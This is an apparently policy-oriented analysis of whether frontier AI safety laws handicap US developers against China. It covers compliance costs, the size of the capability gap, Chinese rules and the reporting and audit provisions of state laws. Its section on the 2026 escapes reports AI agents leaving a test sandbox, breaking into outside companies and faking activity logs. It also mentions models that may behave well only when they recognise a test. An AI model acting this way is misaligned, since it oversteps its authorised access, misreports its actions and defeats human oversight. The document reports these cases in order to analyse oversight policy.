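Anthropic disclosed its spending in a prospectus it filed in October 2026 to sell shares. Nolan reports that the company had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year. Its operating costs were therefore about $17 billion. The compliance team would cost $5 million for half a year, or 0.03% of those costs.

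A more cautious comparison uses 2025, the last full year. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the company's operating loss for that year at more than $8 billion. Revenue in the first half alone was $1.2 billion, so costs for the year were at least $9.2 billion, and $10 million is at most 0.11% of that.

If research slowed in exact proportion to the money diverted, a 0.11% slowdown would delay a developer by about ten hours a year. At that rate, it would take more than 400 years to use up a six-month lead.

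Nobody seems to have estimated what 50 different frontier safety laws would cost a frontier developer, but Rinehart's highest figure allows a rough estimate. Multiplied by 50, it comes to about 140,000 hours, or 70 people working full time. At $500,000 each, they would cost $35 million a year, about 0.1% of what Anthropic was spending in early 2026. This estimate leaves out any savings from overlap between the laws, which would lower it, and any contradictions between them, which would raise it.

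Skilled people are scarcer than money at Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A team of 20 would be only 0.4% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September. But two of the five people on The Future Society's hypothetical team are researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour, and at that ratio a team of 20 would take eight such researchers away from other work. Few people can do that work well, so losing them could hurt Anthropic more than their salaries suggest.

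### What the large developers already do

A law adds less cost when it requires what a company already does. Before any state required it, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published plans for managing catastrophic risks and reports on how they tested their main models. Rinehart quotes Alex Bores's defense of the RAISE Act, which was that it would not require many changes from most AI companies but would remove any economic incentive to "cut corners".

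Making a voluntary practice compulsory still burdens companies. Lawyers will check a safety plan more carefully if the state can fine the company for breaking it, and the company can no longer skip a step when it is in a hurry. Losing that freedom matters most when a competitor is about to release a better model, which is also when the law improves safety most. If companies already do what a law requires, as its defenders may argue, the law adds little safety until one of them wants to stop.

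Abiri goes further and argues that good rules can speed companies up. One of his examples is IBM, which adopted common standards for recording where its data came from and cut by 58% the time it needed to clear outside data. But those were industry standards, so the example is better evidence for standard paperwork than for regulation.

### Approval before release

Requiring approval before release can cause real delay. In the clearest case, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months in 2023 while they completed a compulsory security assessment, according to Abiri. Most leading Chinese models later passed within weeks, once the documentation was standard. The wait doesn't seem to have stopped Baidu's research, because the company unveiled a stronger version less than two months after ERNIE Bot opened to the public. Still, six months is a long time to keep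 a product from customers, and Altman and Smith had good reason to tell the Senate that licensing would slow them down.

Testing can also delay a release even when it costs little. The Future Society assumes that the extra internal tests for a 10^26 FLOP model take more than five months. The testers' salaries are trivial compared with the investment in the model, but if testing could begin only after training ended, customers would wait more than five months for the release. Developers can avoid much of this delay by testing early versions during training, if the law allows it.

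In Europe, privacy law has delayed AI products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after an order from the country's data-protection authority. Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU almost four months later than in the United States and Britain, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Both companies continued to offer their chatbots elsewhere, and neither case involved a rule about catastrophic risk.

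There seems to be no documented case of SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models delaying a frontier release. (Developers have held models back by choice, but the law did not cause those delays.) The lack of cases is weak evidence, because the EU duties took effect only in August 2025 and SB 53 in January 2026. But companies that wanted Congress to override state laws had a strong reason to publicise any delay, though a company might prefer not to reveal that complying with a law had exposed a fault in its model.

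The best-documented interruption in the United States came from the export-control letter of June 2026, not from a safety law. The letter took models off the market after their release. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check their users' nationality. A published rule with a deadline would have given Anthropic time to build such controls.

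### Legal uncertainty, liability and small firms

Vague duties can delay a release even if no official has to approve it. DLA Piper (2025) noted that the original RAISE Act didn't make clear which safeguards were "appropriate" or what risk was "unreasonable". Since the Act would have banned the release of an unreasonably risky model, a cautious company might have spent weeks on legal advice while a reckless one went ahead. Meta gave "legal uncertainties" as a reason for refusing to sign the EU's code of practice, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The code is voluntary, but Meta must still obey the law behind it and show its compliance another way.

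Broad liability for the harm that models cause might also delay releases, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Much of what developers would pay in damages would cover losses that victims would otherwise bear, so it would not add to the country's total losses. The added losses would be legal fees and the benefits of useful models that companies withheld for fear of lawsuits. Those could be large if courts held developers responsible for almost anything a user did with a model.

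Safety rules burden small firms more relative to their size, because much of the work is the same for any company. By Rinehart's highest estimate, complying with the RAISE Act would take up nearly 3% of the staff of a 50-person start-up, but only 0.03% of Anthropic's. Abiri concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, fell hardest on small banks. Ninety percent of them reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some kinds of loan.

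Fortune's *America’s AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) strongly criticizes the patchwork of state laws, but describes the rules as "a manageable cost of doing business" for the technology giants and an "insurmountable barrier" for start-ups. If this is right, it is a good reason to spare start-ups, but it undermines the claim that the patchwork slows the frontier companies that are ahead of China.

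Frontier safety laws mostly spare start-ups. Policy experts at Engine, which lobbies for start-ups, told S&P Global that the RAISE Act would make it harder for them to build AI products. But as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, the amended law applies to companies that train frontier models, not to those that build products on other companies' models.

### Delay to research and training

There seems to be no published measurement of how much any safety rule slows research or training, the effect that matters most to the race. CSIS found little evidence that state laws were slowing AI development, but that was before SB 53 took effect.

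A rule's content gives some indication of how much it will slow developers. SB 1047 would have required companies to meet many of its duties before training, so a company that wasn't ready would have had to wait. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the later law focuses on deployment instead. Publishing a plan or reporting an incident takes staff time, but training can continue in the meantime.

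Some proposals, such as Amodei's speed limit, would slow research on purpose. The low cost of filing reports does not show how much such a limit would burden developers. If it bound only American companies, it would shorten their lead, and how much that mattered would depend on how long the lead is.

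## How large the American lead is, and whether China regulates

By most measurements from 2026, the best American models are four to eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller because they give it as a percentage rather than in months.

### The lead in months

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)). It finds the scores that best fit the test results, then compares a Chinese model with older American models of similar ability.

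CAISI (2026) used this method in April on DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 scored 800, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

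DeepSeek's own tests put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. In one mathematics contest, V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but the contest has become too easy to separate them. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%.

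In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as an OpenAI model from the previous December, so it was roughly six months behind. At hacking, it was about four months behind.

CAISI's chart in May showed the gap widening. The news site The Decoder objects that independent measurements don't show this, and it suspects CAISI of having a political agenda. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI belongs to an administration that wants to show America winning. But independent estimates of the gap's size are similar to CAISI's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Britain's AI Security Institute compared the best closed models with open-weight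 ones, which anyone can download and which are mostly Chinese at the top end. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The strongest challenge to these estimates came on July 16, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But Kimi K3 solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, an expert-level mathematics test, while some American models solved close to 90%, The Decoder reports. *UK AISI / CAISI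 Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found it well behind the newest models at hacking. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind overall and guessed six, which fits these mixed results better than Fedasiuk's conclusion.

American companies have released stronger models since July. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

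A month of lead may also represent more progress than it used to. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months, or eight points on its index. The most capable models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. Both figures can be right only if progress has recently been faster, so four months of lead in 2026 may represent as much progress as seven months did before.

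### Why the percentages mislead

Stanford University's AI Index said in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). It put the best American model 2.7% ahead in ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

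The percentage difference between two Arena ratings means very little. On Arena's front-end coding test, Kimi K3 scored 1,679 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,631, a difference of about 3%. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a 48-point gap implies that voters would prefer Kimi's answer about 57% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, that 57% would stay the same, but the percentage difference would fall to less than 2%. Voters are also better at judging whether a web page looks good than whether a long proof is correct, so their votes are weak evidence of how models perform on the hardest tasks.

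The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older gaps are differences in the share of questions that models answered correctly, so the comparison exaggerates how far China has caught up.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
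| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, April 2026 | The best model from each country | 2.7% |

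Other percentages have the same drawback. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Abiri also cites an earlier fall from 9% to 2% as evidence that no lead in AI lasts. The estimates in months partly support him, since Chinese companies usually match an American model within a year. But by Epoch's index every leading model since 2023 has been American, so the United States has kept its lead, though a short one.

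### Models that companies hold back

All these comparisons depend on when companies release their models. Anthropic announced its restricted Mythos model in April 2026, but a participant in the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* writes that the company was already using it in February. The participant guesses that Moonshot released its latest model within a couple of weeks of finishing it. If so, a comparison of public models would have understated Anthropic's lead by several months.

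This is a commenter's guess, but CAISI's tests of Mythos show that a comparison of public models can miss a lot. Mythos scored 80% on PortBench, while GLM-5.2, which came out two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, scored 42%.

A model that a company doesn't release still matters in a race to build more capable AI, because its developers can use it to write code and run experiments for the next model. Chinese companies may start withholding models too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Alibaba, which has published the weights of many models, has been moving towards closed releases.

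### What produces the lead

Computing power matters most. Companies with more of it can train larger models and run more experiments, which use most of their computing budgets. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. According to Epoch, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

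American export controls help explain the difference, because they restrict sales to China of both advanced chips and the machines that make them. Epoch estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028. But smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate, or about a third of China's AI computing power. The number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

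Chinese developers also save computing power by training their models on answers from American ones, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot, according to The Decoder. Epoch thinks distillation could reduce the computing power a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation requires an existing model to copy, so it is better for catching up than for overtaking.

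The Next Web reports that China leads in energy infrastructure, and it increasingly has an advantage in talent too. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, although more still arrive than leave. However, American private investment in AI was 23 times China's.

Epoch doesn't expect the American lead to narrow much over the next two or three years. The lead may even grow if American companies use their greater computing power to run more AI researchers.

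### How much could safety rules matter beside these?

Complying with 50 separate state frontier safety laws might cost a developer about 0.1% of its spending, by the rough estimate in the previous section. Smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. These figures measure different things, but they differ so much in scale that a government would protect the American lead far more by catching smugglers than by repealing reporting duties.

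Some safety rules would even protect the American lead. Requiring developers to guard a model's weights makes theft harder. A rule that delays a model's public release also delays distillation, since competitors need access to the model to train on its answers.

The China-race argument is a serious objection to a rule that would stop research and bind only Americans, but it is a very weak objection to a requirement to publish a safety plan.

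### The sale of H200 chips

On December 8, 2025, three days before signing the order against state AI laws, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits, but the H200 was several times as powerful as the best chip Nvidia had previously been allowed to sell there.

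Trump said the chip sales to China would support American jobs and preserve the country's lead in AI. Supporters, including David Sacks, argued that Chinese developers who use American chips will stay dependent on American technology, while a ban gives Huawei a captive market. Nvidia can also spend its Chinese revenue on designing better chips.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case and capped sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Chinese officials first held up imports of the chip, partly to protect Huawei, then reportedly let some companies buy it. In October Rendall and colleagues cited a "repeated loosening" of chip controls as a sign that Washington was not consistently acting as if it were in a race.

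If Nvidia sold China 500,000 H200s, China's computing power would increase by about a quarter. An H200 has about the same raw computing speed as an H100, and Epoch's median figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. It is hard to see how someone could accept such a sale and still reject a state safety law on the grounds that its paperwork would help China.

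The best defence of selling Nvidia chips to China is that China would otherwise get the same computing power from Huawei. But Huawei makes far too few chips to replace what Nvidia could sell, at least for the next few years. A stronger version of the defence replaces the race to build the most capable system with Brad Smith's idea of the race, in which the winner is the country whose technology the world uses. Selling chips to China fits that aim well, but safety rules that make foreign customers trust American AI may also fit it.

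### What China requires of its developers

China regulates AI, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The service must uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, visibly and in the file's metadata.

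Much of China's AI regulation is political control. A national standard lists 31 risks that developers should test their services for, beginning with content that threatens the state or the socialist system. The list also includes discrimination, commercial misconduct and privacy violations, but not loss of control. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they barely cover the period when a developer might first discover that a model is deceiving it. California's SB 53 does cover internal use.

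China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, warns that AI could escape human control and recommends precautions, but it is guidance and sets no penalties. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to stronger monitoring of AI risks but does not specify which tests frontier developers must run. China's binding rules mostly address dangers other than loss of control.

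In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked for working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards.

The fourth premise of the China-race argument, that American rules do not slow Chinese developers, is still correct. But Chinese developers face their own delays before release, and Chinese companies stayed within months of the Americans despite Baidu's six-month wait in 2023.

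### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Official Chinese policy is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that this is what policymakers in Beijing want, and that they are not aiming for AGI. He cited the national plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" programme, which promote AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government. The 2017 plan does aim for world leadership by 2030, though a country can lead in using AI without building a superintelligence. That target is probably why OpenAI described the Communist Party as determined to overtake America by then.

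Rendall and colleagues also don't see the secrecy and tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, which would be an odd choice if the goal were a decisive advantage. But the companies may do it to win customers, and could stop once a model became valuable enough to keep private.

However, DeepSeek has made AGI its stated goal, and Alibaba's chief executive spoke in 2025 of going beyond AGI to superintelligence. Epoch sees signs in the latest Five-Year Plan that the government may be moving in the same direction. Chan notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

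China's spending on computing power is harder to interpret. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably want much more capacity. But export controls limit what China can build, so its small data centres may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition.

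On balance, Chinese companies are competing hard to match the best American models, but the evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence is weak. That could change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that by September 2026 both governments were expressing concern about the risks of AI. They had already agreed on one limit in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine, but a limit on training more capable models would require both to give up something they want.

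## Which of the contested rules bear on misalignment

Very few of the state laws that Congress might override concern losing control of AI. States passed 144 AI laws in 2025, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by the tracking service MultiState. Only two, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are frontier safety laws.

| What the state AI laws of 2025 do | Number |
|---|---|
| Restrict deepfakes (AI-made images, sound or video of real people) | 67 |
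| Put duties on companies that develop or use AI, including the two frontier safety laws | 28 |
| Impose no duties, for example by setting up a study group | 27 |
| Govern only the public sector's use of AI | 22 |

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) sorts 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025, some under several headings. Government use of AI accounts for 85, deepfakes for 82, education for 46 and health care for 25. Another 24 deal with automated decisions in areas such as hiring and insurance, ten with chatbots, and two with AI voices in telemarketing. Only 33 of the 276 specifically regulate companies or others that develop or use AI.

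*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts 109 new state AI laws in 2026 by July 1, including 14 on companion chatbots. None was a full frontier safety law, though Connecticut adopted whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees. On July 6, Illinois became the third state with a frontier safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Brennen counted 159 new state AI laws in 2025, so the three frontier safety laws are about 1% of those enacted from the start of 2025 through early July 2026.

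Someone who cares only about loss of control could therefore let Congress override nearly every state AI law without giving up any protection against it. California and New York have restricted the use of AI to set rents, for example, and repealing those limits would not make a misaligned model harder to stop. But a broad ban would also remove the three laws that do bear on loss of control. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked frontier safety laws but spared many deepfake laws, because it exempted criminal law. The June 2026 House draft targets frontier safety laws even more directly, since it covers only state rules on developing models.

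### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them. Nobody had told the models to attack another company. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

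According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and Meta has also reported agents acting without authorisation.

These were small losses of control. OpenAI had given its agents the goal of scoring well on a test, but they pursued it by means the company had not intended and concealed some of what they did. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Nobody was hurt, but a more capable system might have been harder to stop.

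### Published safety plans

A safety plan can prevent loss of control if it commits a company, before the company is in a hurry, to look for signs of misalignment and act on what it finds. SB 53 requires these plans to cover models that only employees use and to address the risk that a model gets around internal oversight (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). As written, the requirement therefore covers the settings where the 2026 escapes happened.

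SB 53 lets each company set its own standards and lower them later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points. SB 53 would require a company to explain such a change but would not prevent it.

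The duty is binding in a limited sense, because California can fine a company for breaking a plan that is still in force. Enforcing it requires someone to check whether companies are following their plans. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at a hearing on August 10, 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Incident reports

A report that an AI model escaped at one company could lead regulators to ask whether other companies have the same weakness, and could show legislators how often such escapes happen.

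SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its incident. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold". Under the law, loss of control of a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). OpenAI published its own account and said it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Anthropic and Meta did not have to report their incidents either, according to Mission Local.

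The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception, so the state could perhaps have read the exception as not covering the agents that faked their logs. It would still have had to show that the deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

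An earlier version of SB 53 would probably have covered the attack. In the summer of 2025, a press release from the California State Senate listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report within 15 days. Late amendments limited some categories to incidents that caused actual harm. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack too. This is plausible, because the bill required reports of incidents that raised the risk of a critical harm, even if no such harm occurred.

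The RAISE Act could not apply, since it takes effect only in January 2027. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice has a broader list of incidents and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. However, lawyers dispute whether European law covers accidents during testing.

Voluntary disclosure has already missed at least one case. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident, undisclosed by the company, in which agents hijacked a German website. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. A legal duty to report escapes would help, but a company can report only the escapes it notices, and the duty would give a careless company a reason not to look for them, so rules on monitoring would also be needed.

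OpenAI said in August 2026 that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A year earlier, it had written to Newsom about Chinese competition.

### Whistleblower protection

If an engineer sees a model disabling its monitoring tools and the managers decide to carry on, whistleblower protection lets the engineer tell the authorities without being fired. This protection works for secret models as well as public ones, and takes up almost none of a company's research time.

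California protects too few people for whistleblowing to work reliably. SB 53's special protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a problem by accident may not qualify. Late amendments also removed contractors, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025) criticises these changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

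New York dropped whistleblower protection from the RAISE Act before it became law, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such protection is cheap and gives early warning. Illinois included it. Whistleblower protection only permits people to speak, though, and doesn't require the company to disclose anything or the state to act on what they report.

### Models that stay inside the company

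On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem was fixable, and others thought training should stop.

Employees' doubts about a model would not trigger an incident report in California, because they are not an incident. But SB 53 also requires regular summaries of risk from internal use, which are more relevant here. If Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the models that worried their staff, the Office of Emergency Services should have received summaries.

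The public can't find out whether it did, because another late amendment made the summaries confidential. There are good reasons to keep some details secret, since a description of how a model evades its monitors might help someone misuse it. But the state could publish how many summaries it has received, and from whom, without revealing those details.

According to Axios, employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is clearly right about misalignment, because an internal model may write the company's code and run its experiments, with access to systems that customers can't reach. A rule that applies only to released models would not cover it, however much the company relied on it.

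### Outside audits

An auditor who can read a company's logs may find a problem that its staff missed or its managers preferred to ignore. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, and their inquiry shows both how much this access can reveal and what a company can withhold when it sets the terms of the inquiry.

OpenAI let the investigators examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. We therefore know a good deal about what the agents did but much less about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" after seeing red flags. A compulsory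 audit could test that claim if the law, rather than the company, set its scope.

The Illinois audits do not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the auditor checks the company against the company's own plan, a company with a weak plan can pass. A yearly audit may also come too late for a fast-moving problem such as the Hugging Face attack, which took place and became public within weeks.

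The EU's code requires outside evaluation of models, but lets a company skip it if the model resembles one already considered safe or if the company can't find qualified evaluators. CSIS reports that even this version was fiercely contested. The first exception could let a misaligned model skip outside evaluation, because two models of similar ability can have learned different aims.

### Government testing before release

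Government testers might catch a dangerous model before millions of people use it, and they have less reason than the developer to overlook a bad result. CAISI now has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements are voluntary, as is the NSA's scheme under the order of June 2026.

Testing models at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. One of the models involved had not been released, and it escaped while OpenAI was running a test. Measuring a dangerous ability with the safeguards off is itself dangerous unless the test environment is secure, whether the government or a company runs the test. Testing a model before a company uses it widely among its own staff would come closer to addressing the problem. If Trump had not revoked it, Biden's 2023 order would have required companies to give the government test results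 even for unreleased models.

A good test result is also weaker evidence about misalignment than about skill. If a model fails to hack a practice network after many attempts, testers have some evidence that it can't. But a model that behaves honestly in a test may be honest, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Interpretability research could eventually help testers tell the difference.

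### The power to order corrections or stop a model

A government can prevent loss of control most directly by making a developer fix a model or switch it off. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't give officials that power, though the proposed FRONTIER Act would. The export-control letter of June 2026 had nearly the same effect in practice, but it concerned foreigners' access, and Anthropic's American employees could have kept using the models.

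The European Commission has more authority. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. It can investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales. It can also require them to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market.

The 2026 escapes are the first serious test of these powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the Commission's AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that in its first requests the office asked developers, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't escape. No American regulator has clear authority to make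 a frontier developer answer such a question.

Stanciuc (2026), drawing on a Bloomberg report, writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. A case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their research properly, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such failures.

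Even if the Commission wins, its strongest remedy, keeping a model off the European market, does not stop a developer from using the model internally in San Francisco. A fine might still make the developer more careful, and Congress can't remove the risk of a fine by overriding state laws.

Any power to stop a model depends on officials finding out in time. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack only after it was over and OpenAI had made it public.

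### Does disclosure give false comfort?

Publishing a plan does not change a model's goals, and a company can report every accident on time while building something it can't control. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) examines whether regulation centred on disclosure deals adequately with catastrophic risk, and finds SB 53 a limited foundation. A disclosure law might even do harm if people treat a lack of reports as evidence of safety. Anyone relying on SB 53 reports to learn about escapes in the summer of 2026 would have concluded that there weren't any.

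Defenders of disclosure reply that outsiders can't act on information they don't have. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" for legislators: acting early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for better rules later. The American Enterprise Institute, which had published Rinehart's criticism of the RAISE Act, also accepts much of this argument. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

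The events of 2026 favour the reply. Bonta's investigation, the European requests and OpenAI's call for a stronger law all came after the Hugging Face attack became public. But the public learned of the attack from the victim and from OpenAI's voluntary account, not from a report under SB 53. These events therefore support disclosure in general more than the version California passed. Requiring a report whenever a model gets out of a test environment and into someone else's computers, even if no one is hurt, would close the most obvious gap and take very little research time.

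A rule on how companies train models would address misalignment more directly. Ro Khanna, a California congressman who opposed SB 1047, wants a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, which he blames for the OpenAI incident. His explanation is plausible because a system that learns from rewards may learn to get a high score by any available means. But nobody yet knows which training methods reliably produce the intended aims, so the institute could at first require little beyond tests and records. It would also need to know what had gone wrong at each company, and companies can now keep most of that information to themselves.

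## What follows if misalignment is the larger danger

Someone who fears misalignment more than China might still want American developers to go faster, because a longer lead could give them time to make AI safe. Mathematical models of races give different results on whether a lead helps, mainly because they use different assumptions about what the trailing side will do.

### How a careless team can win

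*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Many later models build on it.

Each team has a random level of capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner gets a working AI with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

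Safety therefore slows a team down, and a weak team can beat a strong one by skimping on it. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1, so it loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3. The winning team then has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

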